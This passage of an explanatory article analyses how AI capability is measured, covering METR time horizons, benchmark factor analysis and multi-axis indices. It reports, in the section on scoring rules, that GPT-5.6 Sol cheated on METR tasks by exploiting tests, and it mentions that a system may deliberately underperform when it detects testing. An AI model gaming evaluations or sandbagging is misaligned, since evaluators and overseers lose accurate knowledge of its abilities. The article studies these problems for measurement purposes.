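They also changed the estimates. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. Lower estimates for old systems and higher ones for new systems made the trend steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Much of the apparent acceleration since 2023 therefore depends on which tasks METR happened to include.

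This reply to the critics is only partly convincing. METR has human times for just 5 of the 31 longest tasks, one fewer than in the old suite, and estimates the rest. Kwa argues that errors in these estimates hardly affect the long-run trend, because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. He also reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham worries that a consistent error in the long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Between the original GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about six and a half times. If METR's estimates for the long tasks were all double the true times, up to one of those doublings would not be real, and the error would fall entirely in the most recent part of the trend.

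### The latest values and the ceiling

Time Horizon 1.1 gives these values for systems that led the field or came close to it:

| System | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
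| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | not reliable |

The first four date from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and the correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. On May 8, it added Claude Mythos Preview, the last system on this version of the chart, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

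*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs both tasks a system can do and tasks it can't to locate the system's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the results give little evidence of where its ability ends. David Rein of METR said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The formula shows how serious this problem can be. If a system solves 80% of eight-hour tasks, the longest available, its 50% horizon would be 32 hours with a slope of 1 and 81 hours with a slope of 0.6. Only results on longer tasks could show which slope is right. The same problem makes new benchmarks look too hard, but there it occurs at the bottom of the curve instead of the top.

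The result is informative despite the noise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, but by early March she had concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. Even the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, was about equal to the estimate for the previous leader on her list, released only two and a half months earlier.

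### When the scoring rule decides the estimate

In June 2026, METR reported three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The result depended on how METR scored runs in which the system cheated, passing by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. Counting those runs as failures gives the lowest horizon, and counting them as successes gives the highest. Any compromise, such as leaving them out, gives a horizon in between.

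The top figure is at least 24 times the bottom one, which is about 13 months of progress at the 89-day doubling time METR measured for the period since 2024. The choice matters so much because the estimate was already near the ceiling, where a few results on the longest tasks determine the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

None of the three rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure measures what the system achieved honestly, but a system that took a shortcut might have managed the task without one, so 11.3 hours could well be too low. Counting it as success credits the system with work it never did. The low figure is more useful to a buyer who wants the work done. Someone worried about what the system could do if it stopped cheating has reason to consider a higher figure, though METR did not regard these figures as robust.

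METR normally deals with cheating before it publishes. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, several people review them, and METR then decides how to score them. This works well when only a few runs are doubtful and the suite has plenty of tasks the system can't do.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but four human attempts at a 100-hour task would take 400 hours of professional time, and some would fail. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next set of measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Systems did worse where success required judgment. When they had to design new AI evaluations,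 METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another task, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these are closer to real research, but a program can't grade all of them, so the measurement also depends on human graders.

### From benchmark scores to time horizons

If the same ability drives both benchmark scores and success on METR's tasks, a system's capability on the common scale should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of its horizon. Ho and colleagues tested this on the systems in METR's original data. They fitted the line to a random 60% or so of the systems and used the others to check it, with the result

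time horizon = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

where *C* is capability and the horizon is in minutes. Each extra unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40.

The R² between the combined scale and the logarithm of the horizon is 0.85. Most single benchmarks do worse. Of the 38 benchmarks in the collection, 20 shared too few systems with METR's data to be tested. The median R² for the other 18 was 0.62, and for SWE-bench Verified it was negative, which is surprising for a test of programming. Six benchmarks had a higher R² than the combined scale, including FrontierMath with 0.97, but each had at most 13 systems in common with METR, about half as many as the combined scale. A high R² is easy to get with so few systems, so those six are weak evidence against combining the scores.

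For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, the formula gives exp(5.20), or about 180 minutes. METR's own values are 138 minutes on the original suite and 214 on the new one, so the prediction lands between them. The same calculation for some other systems gives a more mixed picture:

| System | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR, original suite | METR, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
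| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 86 minutes | 101 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |

The formula's estimates are close to METR's measured horizons for the three OpenAI systems, but only 43% to 66% of the measured horizons for the two Claude systems. METR's tasks are mostly software, so this fits the earlier sign that Claude systems are better at code than expected from their overall capability. The comparison is rough because the effort settings may differ and results from some of these systems were probably used to fit the line.

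The formula also turns the trend in capability into a doubling time for horizons. The main text of Ho and colleagues gives around 5 months, but the arithmetic in their footnote gives about 4. The footnote is right about the sum. At 0.55 units a year, horizons grow by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, and

12 × ln 2 / ln 7.6 ≈ 4.1 months

A doubling time of 5 months would need capability to rise by only 0.45 units a year, the bottom of their interval.

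On the ECI scale, where one unit of capability is about 24 points, the horizon doubles with every 4.5 points or so. Naam reports a similar rule of thumb of about five points for each doubling of the 80% horizon. He also cites Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best available systems had a horizon of 30 to 40 hours. This estimate extends the line well past 16 hours, where METR's suite could no longer provide reliable horizons to check it against. Small errors in capability also produce large errors in the horizon. If *C* is wrong by 0.2, about the spread of the ten best systems when Ho and colleagues wrote, the horizon is wrong by a factor of two.

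## Whether one number is enough

Ho and colleagues give each system a single capability number, *C*, and in their equation the expected score on every benchmark rises with it. If one system should beat another on one benchmark, it should therefore beat it on all of them, and two systems with equal *C* should get the same score on any given benchmark. Nobody expects real scores to fit this exactly, so the claim to test is that the exceptions are small and irregular enough to treat as noise. The formula for time horizons gives some reason for doubt, because its estimates were close for three OpenAI systems but only about half the measured values for two Claude systems.

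### Principal components and factors

Statisticians have two standard methods for finding how many numbers are needed to summarize each system's scores in a table with a row for each system and a column for each benchmark. In principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from system to system. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. Each later component is the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with all earlier components, until the components account for all the variation in the table.

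How much the first component explains depends mostly on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If there are *p* benchmarks with equal spread and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (p − 1) r) / p

Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. With those values the formula gives about 75%, so saying that one component explains three quarters of the variance is roughly the same as saying that benchmarks correlate at 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This difference is small, but there would be none if one number fully described a system's capability.

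The second method, factor analysis, adds an error term:

x = Lf + e

Here *x* is a system's list of scores, *f* is its one or more hidden factors, *L* contains the loadings, which set how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor, and *e* is whatever affects one benchmark alone. Spearman introduced the method in 1904 for human test-takers. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that it is meant to separate the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) points out that principal component analysis amounts to setting *e* to zero. If a benchmark penalises systems for an odd answer format, a factor model can attribute the effect to that benchmark, while principal component analysis has to include it in what looks like capability.

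The equation of Ho and colleagues is in effect a one-factor model with a logistic curve. Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide whether a model needs more factors. They generate random tables of the same size as the real one and keep only the factors that explain more of the variation in the real table than the corresponding factors explain in the random tables.

### A few components from many benchmarks

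Psychologists were the first to try this on language models. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 systems. The version that caught on in AI research came a year later. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) gathered scores for 77 openly available systems from 21 families, where a family is a set of systems of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English.

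The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. Ruan and colleagues call the first component, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, general capability. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mostly programming.

They then compared the components with training compute. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9, which supports the assumption Ho and colleagues make about compute. Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability, but the same few components seemed to describe all of them. Researchers could therefore study how capability grows by using other people's systems instead of training their own, and could try to predict performance on harder tasks from performance on easier ones.

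Later analyses found a large first factor but differ on whether it is enough. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 systems and ten benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and parallel analysis supported keeping only that factor. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explained almost 70%, but parallel analysis allowed up to three, and the number that predicted best varied from case to case.

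The highest figure, 90%, comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and is based on 19 systems and five benchmarks. The five did not include MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its correlation with the programming test HumanEval was 0.04, so including it would probably have lowered the figure.

The choice of systems matters as much as the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that correlations come out higher for benchmarks that span a long period, because systems released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose that within any one year, systems' scores on a coding test and a vision test are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, but that average scores on both tests rise by 20 points a year. Over four years of data, the correlation between the tests is about 0.95 and the first component explains over 97% of the variance,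 even though a buyer choosing among this year's systems would learn nothing about vision from the coding scores.

### "Claudiness"

One way to see past this shared growth is to remove the first component, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* does with the 39 benchmarks then in the index. The largest remaining pattern separates systems that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics from systems with the opposite profile. It is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude systems are typical of the first group.

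A second number for each system could represent this:

score(m, b) = σ( α_b (C_m − D_b) + w_b K_m )

where K_m is the system's Claudiness and w_b is how much it matters on benchmark *b*. If *w* is 0.5 on a coding test and −0.5 on a mathematics test, a system with K = 1 whose general capability would earn it 50% on both should score 62% on the first and 38% on the second. The single-number equation has to treat that difference of 24 points as error.

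The pattern has partly lasted. Epoch AI now also computes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude systems of nearly every generation do better on the software index than on the general one. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both score within a point of their general values on the mathematics index, closer than earlier Claude systems did. If so, the second component may reflect what one company has concentrated on more than any lasting division between kinds of ability, and its content could change with the company's priorities.

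### A general factor and what is left over

Component analyses of overall scores can't show whether the questions inside a benchmark belong together. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six structures that might lie behind the answers of more than 4,000 systems to individual questions. The answers came from six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable systems. The table gives each structure's misfit, which measures how badly it reproduces the correlations between questions, and its AUC, which is the chance that it gives a higher probability to a correct hidden answer than to a wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

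| Structure | Misfit (RMSEA) | AUC on hidden answers |
|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| An unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| A related factor for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor acting through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus related benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

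Hardy and colleagues prefer the fifth structure, which psychometricians call a bifactor model. The last structure reproduces the correlations slightly better but predicts hidden answers much worse, a typical sign of overfitting. One general factor alone predicts hidden answers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.90, and the six extra factors raise that to 0.95. Benchmark factors with no general factor predict them just as well, presumably because a system's other answers on the same benchmark best predict its next one. But the general factor is needed to explain why systems that do well on one benchmark do well on the others.

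There are reasons to interpret the extra factors cautiously. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures could still fit well, so a benchmark's name only partly indicates what its questions have in common. They also acknowledge that bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and that nobody has checked whether the same happens with language models.

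The choice of structure matters most at the top of the ranking. Ranking systems by the estimated general factor instead of the leaderboard's own average left the overall order much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Around 90% of systems in the top tenth stayed there, but only one system in the top 1% kept its place in that group. A buyer comparing first and fifth place is therefore relying on the part of the ranking that depends most on how the scores are combined.

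### Ability or size?

A more basic objection is that the first factor may reflect a model's size rather than an ability. Larger language models do better on almost everything, so a table that mixes small and large ones will produce a strong first factor whatever else is true. The factor might then be an indirect estimate of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which one could look up for a model but which has no equivalent in the people psychologists study.

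Hardy and colleagues' results fit this suspicion. Their general factor rose steeply and consistently with system size, while the factors specific to individual benchmarks barely changed, except MMLU-Pro's. The factor specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, depended mainly on how developers had tuned a system after its initial training.

Kearns tried to separate size from ability. He took 4,395 systems from the same leaderboard, with under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, and their scores on 19 sets of problems from a collection called BIG-Bench Hard, which range from tracking shuffled objects to detecting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between the sets was 0.64. For each set, he then fitted a logistic curve of score against the logarithm of size and kept only the part of the scores that size did not explain. The average correlation between these remainders was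 0.48. The largest eigenvalue, which measures how much variation the strongest shared dimension captures, fell by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34. Size therefore accounted for some of the shared variation, but most of it remained after he removed the effect of size.

His main model, which he calls the structured capabilities model, lets size influence the factors without determining them:

f = w log n + ε

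Here *n* is the number of parameters, *w* sets how much each factor grows with size, and ε is the part of a system's ability that size doesn't predict. Kearns also corrected the scores for guessing and converted them to logits. He compared this with an ordinary factor model of the raw scores, using five factors in both. The factors' shares of the common variance were:

| Scores | Size in the model? | Largest factors |
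|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Logits | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Logits | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The middle row makes it hard to accept Kearns's conclusion, drawn from comparing the first and last rows, that the dominant factor was a proxy for size and disappears once the model includes size separately. Converting scores to logits was enough to break up the dominant factor, and adding size then changed almost nothing. All three large factors in the last row also still rise with size, with R² values of 0.38, 0.55 and 0.42. The original dominant factor had an R² of only 0.47 with size, so size accounted for less than half of its variation.

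Including size did improve the model's scores on two standard measures that weigh fit against the number of parameters, although the fit itself was slightly worse.

Kearns also tested his model's predictions. He set aside one set of problems and estimated the systems' capabilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the set he had put aside to learn how its scores depended on those capabilities, then predicted the top 20%. He repeated this for every set. The average squared error, on the logit scale, was 1.16 for his model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The advantage over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single set of problems about sequences of events. The poor result for size alone is more important. If the general factor were only a stand-in for size, replacing it with size should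 have increased the error only slightly, but the error roughly tripled.

As Hardy and colleagues note, many systems on this leaderboard are modified copies of a few originals, so the 4,395 systems provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated systems would. No one can repeat the analysis on most of the leading commercial systems, because their developers do not publish the systems' sizes.

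The objection matters for some uses of the factor and not for others. Size is a cause of ability, so it is not necessarily a rival explanation of the scores. Older children know more words than younger ones because of their age, but they really do know more words. For predicting how a system will do on a new task, it makes no difference whether its capability came from more parameters or better training. The objection matters a great deal to someone choosing between two systems of the same size, because differences in size account for much of the general factor's apparent strength in a mixed group.

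### People on the same scale

A single scale works less well when it includes people. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* used human scores from published studies to add groups of people to Ho and colleagues' table, treating each group as if it were an AI system. The aim was to give the numbers a familiar meaning, such as "as good as a specialist with a PhD". With all the benchmarks included, the average person ranked as more capable than the specialists.

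Some benchmarks are easy for people and have been hard for AI. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, ordinary online workers score 77% and graduates in science and engineering score 98%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, people who have or are studying for a PhD in another field score 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Many AI systems, though no longer the best ones, have done well on GPQA and badly on ARC-AGI.

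No choice of difficulties and slopes can reproduce both results. If the graduates are expected to beat a system on ARC-AGI, their *C* must be higher than the system's. But then they are also expected to beat it on GPQA, because the expected score rises with *C* on every benchmark. Changing a benchmark's difficulty raises or lowers both expected scores together but never reverses their order.

Average people ranked above better-educated people because each group had only a few scores, mostly from different tests. Researchers had tested average people mostly on the common-sense benchmarks and specialists mostly on the hard science ones. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab assumed that specialists would get 100% on tests where average people score above 90%, most of the expert groups moved back above the average person. More human data would probably fix this problem, but it would not remove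 the conflict between the results for people and those for AI systems.

For its main results, the Lab removed eight benchmarks that are easy for people. The groups then fell into the expected order: 0.55 for the average person, 1.54 for educated people outside their field, 2.54 for specialists, 2.97 for committees of specialists and 4.53 for top performers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was level with the specialists, and the trend line for the best AI systems had crossed the specialists' level in May 2025. But the Lab got this order by keeping only the benchmarks where roughly the same things are hard for people and AI. As the Lab acknowledges, the May 2025 date applies to technical and scientific test questions, not to capability in general.

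### Four axes instead of one

The Lab had said that it was working on a scale with several axes, and a four-axis version of the index followed in September 2026. Each test-taker *m*, human or AI, has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and the expected score on benchmark *b* is

c_b + (1 − c_b) σ( λ_b1 θ_m1 + λ_b2 θ_m2 + λ_b3 θ_m3 + λ_b4 θ_m4 − d_b )

Here c_b is the score from guessing alone. The loadings λ, all positive, set how much each ability counts on that benchmark, and d_b is the weighted total of abilities that gives a score halfway between guessing and perfect. Because the abilities add up, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the computation did not converge.

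They named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most and on the others least:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, another visual test |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA's science questions, FrontierMath, hazardous biology and chemistry questions |
| Agentic Capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro and other long tasks in software and freelance work |
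| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests, such as BoolQ and OpenBookQA |

The axis names are interpretations. The fourth axis seems to reflect a time period more than a skill, because its most typical benchmarks have no scores from systems released after mid-2024, and the positions of recent systems on it come almost entirely from the model's assumptions.

The data are sparse for a model this complex. Only 6% of the cells in the table hold a score, compared with about 20% in Ho and colleagues' table, partly because each effort setting of a system counts as a separate test-taker. The model has to estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores.

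### Why several sets of axes can fit

More data would help with that, but even with a full table, using two or more dimensions makes the axes themselves partly arbitrary. On a one-dimensional scale, only the zero and the unit are arbitrary.

Suppose benchmark A has science questions, benchmark B has puzzles, and a score's logit is a weighted sum of the test-taker's abilities. Three accounts fit the same eight scores. In the first, A requires knowledge and B requires puzzle skill. In the second, A requires only general ability, and B requires general ability plus puzzle skill. In the third, B requires only general ability, and A requires general ability plus knowledge.

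| | A | B | Knowledge, puzzle skill | General ability, puzzle knack | General ability, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 88% | 50% | 2, 0 | 2, −2 | 0, 2 |
| System Q | 73% | 88% | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, −1 |
| Average person | 50% | 88% | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 2, −2 |
| Specialist | 88% | 95% | 2, 3 | 2, 1 | 3, −1 |

All three accounts reproduce every score. For example, System Q's 88% on B has a logit of 2, which is its puzzle skill in the first account, 1 + 1 in the second and its general ability in the third. But P has more general ability than Q in the second account and less in the third. Testing more systems on A and B would not show which account is right, because all three can fit any pair of scores. Adding a third benchmark that drew equally on science and puzzles would not help either, because the accounts would still make the same predictions, with loadings of ½ and ½ in the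 first and 1 and ½ in the other two.

Choosing among these accounts requires an outside assumption, for example that a specialist is at least as good as an average person at everything. That would rule out the second account, where the specialist has less of a knack for puzzles (1 against 2), but not the first or third.

The four-axis index had much the same problem. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of its model produced two different sets of axes. Requiring specialists to be at least as good as educated people outside the field on every axis, and committees to be at least as good as their members, still left two sets. All the runs agreed on the axes after the addition of a weaker assumption about AI, that each new release in a series such as Claude Opus probably improves on the last, and by more if more time has passed. The runs still disagreed about where some human groups belong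 along those axes. With three axes and the same assumptions, the runs again produced different sets of axes.

These assumptions are plausible, but they affect the results. An index built on the expectation that new releases improve on every skill can't show whether they do.

### How much the extra axes add

Adding parameters nearly always improves a model's fit to the scores it was fitted to, so the builders compared versions on left-out scores. Their measure, the expected log predictive density, is based on the probability density that a model fitted to all the other scores gives to the left-out score. It is the sum of the natural logarithms of these densities, with each score left out in turn. In practice a shortcut avoids refitting the model thousands of times. A model does well if it puts much of its probability close to the actual score, and badly if it concentrates its probability far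 from that score or spreads it very widely.

The four-axis version beat the one-dimensional version by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33, counting only the scores for which the shortcut is reliable. If a gain of 1,000 were spread evenly over 2,000 scores, each would contribute 0.5, so the better model would typically give the true score e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as much density. That is a large improvement, and chance can't explain it. Adding the two assumptions to four axes added about 107, and going from three axes to four added about 191, so most of the gain came from the second and third axes.

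People comparing AI systems may not need four numbers, though. For this comparison, the builders put all the benchmarks back into the one-dimensional version, including those that are easy for people, and kept the human groups in the table. They had already found that a single scale works poorly under those conditions. A test on AI systems alone would probably show a smaller gain, since in Zhu's data three factors predicted hidden scores only slightly better than a plain average did. The table also contains closely related results, such as GPQA Diamond and its separate biology and chemistry scores. When one of these is left out, the others remain, and a model with an axis for science can make better use of them to predict the missing score.

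Using four axes instead of one changes how AI systems compare with people. On a single scale, the best systems passed specialists in May 2025. On four axes, they have already passed every human group in scientific knowledge, but the central forecast is that they will not reach specialists in abstract puzzles until spring 2027. The science result needs some caution, because the index places every system since 2023 above all the human groups, which is surprising when specialists score 81% on GPQA Diamond. The builders' explanation is that the science benchmarks reward recall across a whole field more than the ability to do science, and even specialists get only 43% on the chemistry questions about hazardous materials.

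### Choosing between one number and several

One number works well for following AI progress over several years. Systems released years apart differ on nearly every benchmark, so the general component accounts for most of the difference between them, and it takes only a few scores to estimate. For the same reasons, it is useful for ranking systems that are far apart in capability, or for making a first guess at a score nobody has measured. Estimating four abilities from six scores would make all three uses less reliable unless strong assumptions made up for the missing data.

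A single number is a poor guide to small differences between systems. Earlier Claude systems had index values for mathematics more than a point below their overall values, so one of them could lead a rival by a point overall and still be the worse choice for mathematics. An index for the specific field, like Epoch AI's for software and mathematics, is more useful for that choice if enough benchmarks in the field have scores for both systems.

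Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised system may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. This matters little for tracking the general frontier, but it could be serious if a regulator used low ECI values to exempt systems from further tests for a particular danger, such as help with chemical weapons. The system most worth testing might be unremarkable at everything else.

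## What must be true for scores to reveal capability

Inferring a system's capability from its scores, whether as one number or four, rests on seven assumptions, none of which is strictly true. Some failures of these assumptions change which system looks better, while others change only how far apart the systems seem to be.

### More capability never lowers the expected score

In the equations used by Ho and colleagues and by METR, the expected score always rises with capability. If it fell at high capability, a low score could come from a weak system or a very strong one, and the score alone wouldn't show which.

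Real results are less orderly. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that some systems solve fewer of FrontierMath's easier problems than others do but more of its hardest ones. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro seemed to be such a pair. One solved about 40% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 20% of Tier 4, while the other solved about 60% and 5%. The more capable of the two, whichever it is, therefore did worse on one of the sets.

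An estimate of capability can also fall when results improve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which failed some short tasks in METR's suite. Changing those failures to successes lowers its 50% time horizon by about 25%. The fitted curve becomes steeper, so it drops below 50% at a shorter task length, although the 80% horizon rises.

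Such reversals seem to be uncommon, and combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of any one of them. A score that falls while systems improve at most other things may also mean that the test is too specialised, perhaps because it measures a skill that developers no longer train for.

### The same curve holds for every system

The equation of Ho and colleagues gives each benchmark one difficulty and one slope, whichever system takes it. A system whose developer trained it on similar tasks, or on the questions themselves, has an advantage that the equation leaves out. Writing that advantage as *g* gives

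score(m, b) = σ( α_b (C_m + g_mb − D_b) )

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a one-unit advantage raises an expected score of 50% to 73%. Psychometricians call such an advantage differential item functioning, meaning that a question is easier for one group than for another of equal ability.

Leaked questions are the clearest case of scores failing to reveal capability. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI had audited SWE-bench Verified and found that leading systems had seen some of its problems in training. A system that has seen a problem may recall the fix instead of working it out.

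How much this matters depends on who benefits. If every system had the same advantage *g* on a benchmark, the fit would simply treat the benchmark as easier, because

C_m + g − D_b = C_m − (D_b − g)

and no capability estimate would change. The estimates go wrong when one developer gains more than another, which affects the ranking, or when the advantage grows from year to year, which makes progress look faster than it is.

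Ho and colleagues looked for this effect in benchmarks released since 2024. They compared nine benchmarks on which at least one of eight large developers had published a result with ten on which none had. They estimated capabilities separately from each group, using a shared benchmark to align the two scales. Estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks developers report, less than three months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced a gap that large, with p-values between 0.1 and 0.37.

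This is mildly reassuring. But the test can't detect an advantage that all systems share, and a developer can train on tasks that resemble a benchmark without publishing a score on it. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could also have missed a moderate effect.

### Testers gave every system a comparable set-up

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The system scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, which the foundation uses to compare developers' systems on equal terms, and 99.9% with a set-up that included OpenAI's own features for managing context (the information a system can use as it works).

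The logits of the two scores are about 0.5 and 6.9. If ARC-AGI-3 had the slope that Epoch AI estimates for the original ARC-AGI, 0.21 per index point, the gap would correspond to about 30 index points, or more than two years of progress at the frontier. That figure depends heavily on the last few puzzles, since a score of 99% instead of 99.9% would cut it to about 19 points. An index based on dozens of benchmarks would also move far less. Even so, the set-up can make more difference than the choice between rival systems.

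Both scores are valid. The lower one is better for ranking systems, because rival systems get the same tools. The higher one may be more useful to a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's features. Taking each system's highest score, as Epoch AI does, favours developers who put more effort into the set-up.

Small differences in set-up matter too. Jo and Wilson treat the result on a question as the sum of the system's true level, random error, and separate shifts caused by the question's wording, settings such as how randomly the system picks its words, and the surrounding instructions. Asking more questions averages out the random error but not the shifts. Benchmark writers usually give each question a single wording, and the same few people write all the questions. If their style lowers a system's score by five percentage points, adding ten thousand questions in that style will make the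 score more precise but leave it five points too low.

Testing each question in many wordings helps if the wordings resemble those people would naturally use, though nobody can fully check that they do. A system may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, and then even a good set-up won't reveal what it can do.

### Results are not missing because they were bad

Many of the gaps in Ho and colleagues' table are related to capability, since testers rarely run weak systems on very hard benchmarks. These gaps do little harm by themselves, because the fit accounts for the difficulty of the tests each system took. Gaps are a serious problem when a developer decides whether to publish a score after seeing it.

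Suppose a system should score 50% on each of eight benchmarks, and its actual scores scatter around that with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the developer publishes only the best four scores, and reports them truthfully, they will average about 57%. If the benchmarks have a slope of 1, the system's estimated capability will be too high by about 0.29 units, or half a year of progress.

Epoch AI's own tests and the independent leaderboards reduce this bias. In the example, adding an equal number of unselected scores would roughly halve the error. The bias would still be larger for systems that few outsiders have tested.

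Sometimes a result is missing because the system can't take the test. As Lewis understands it, the ECI leaves out vision benchmarks when it scores systems that cannot process images. He compares this to giving an IQ test to a blind person. A zero on the visual questions would be an absurd measure of the person's intelligence, but it would reflect a real limit on what they can do unaided. Leaving out the vision benchmarks makes sense for a buyer who needs only text, but it would mislead one who wants a system to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

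### The questions are sound

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 of its 500 problems, the ones that systems often failed. At least 59.4% of those 138, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. If each of those tests accepted only one particular fix, a perfect programmer who had never seen the fixes would score about 84% on the whole benchmark. A system that had seen them in training could score higher, so a few extra points near the top of this benchmark may reflect memory instead of skill.

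The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 problems. OpenAI chose problems that systems kept failing, and faults were most likely there.

Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4. Faulty problems had capped scores on the old Tier 4 at about 60%, so those scores could hardly have shown progress beyond that level.

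Epoch AI rescales scores to allow for known faults in the questions. This works when a faulty question lowers every system's score by the same amount. It works less well when the answer key contains a natural mistake, because a weaker system that makes the same mistake gets credit for it. Correcting the questions is better, but this in effect creates a new benchmark, and someone has to run the older systems on it before using it to estimate the trend.

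### Equal steps on the scale are equal gains

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the ECI scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Other things people care about need not rise linearly with the index, and the time horizon does not.

Benchmark scores can't show whether the scale is linear in this sense. Bending the scale, like shifting or stretching it, changes no predicted score, as long as one also adjusts the curve that turns capability into a score. Take a new scale, S = e^C, and write K_b for e^(D_b). Then

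σ( α_b (C_m − D_b) ) = S_m^α_b / ( S_m^α_b + K_b^α_b )

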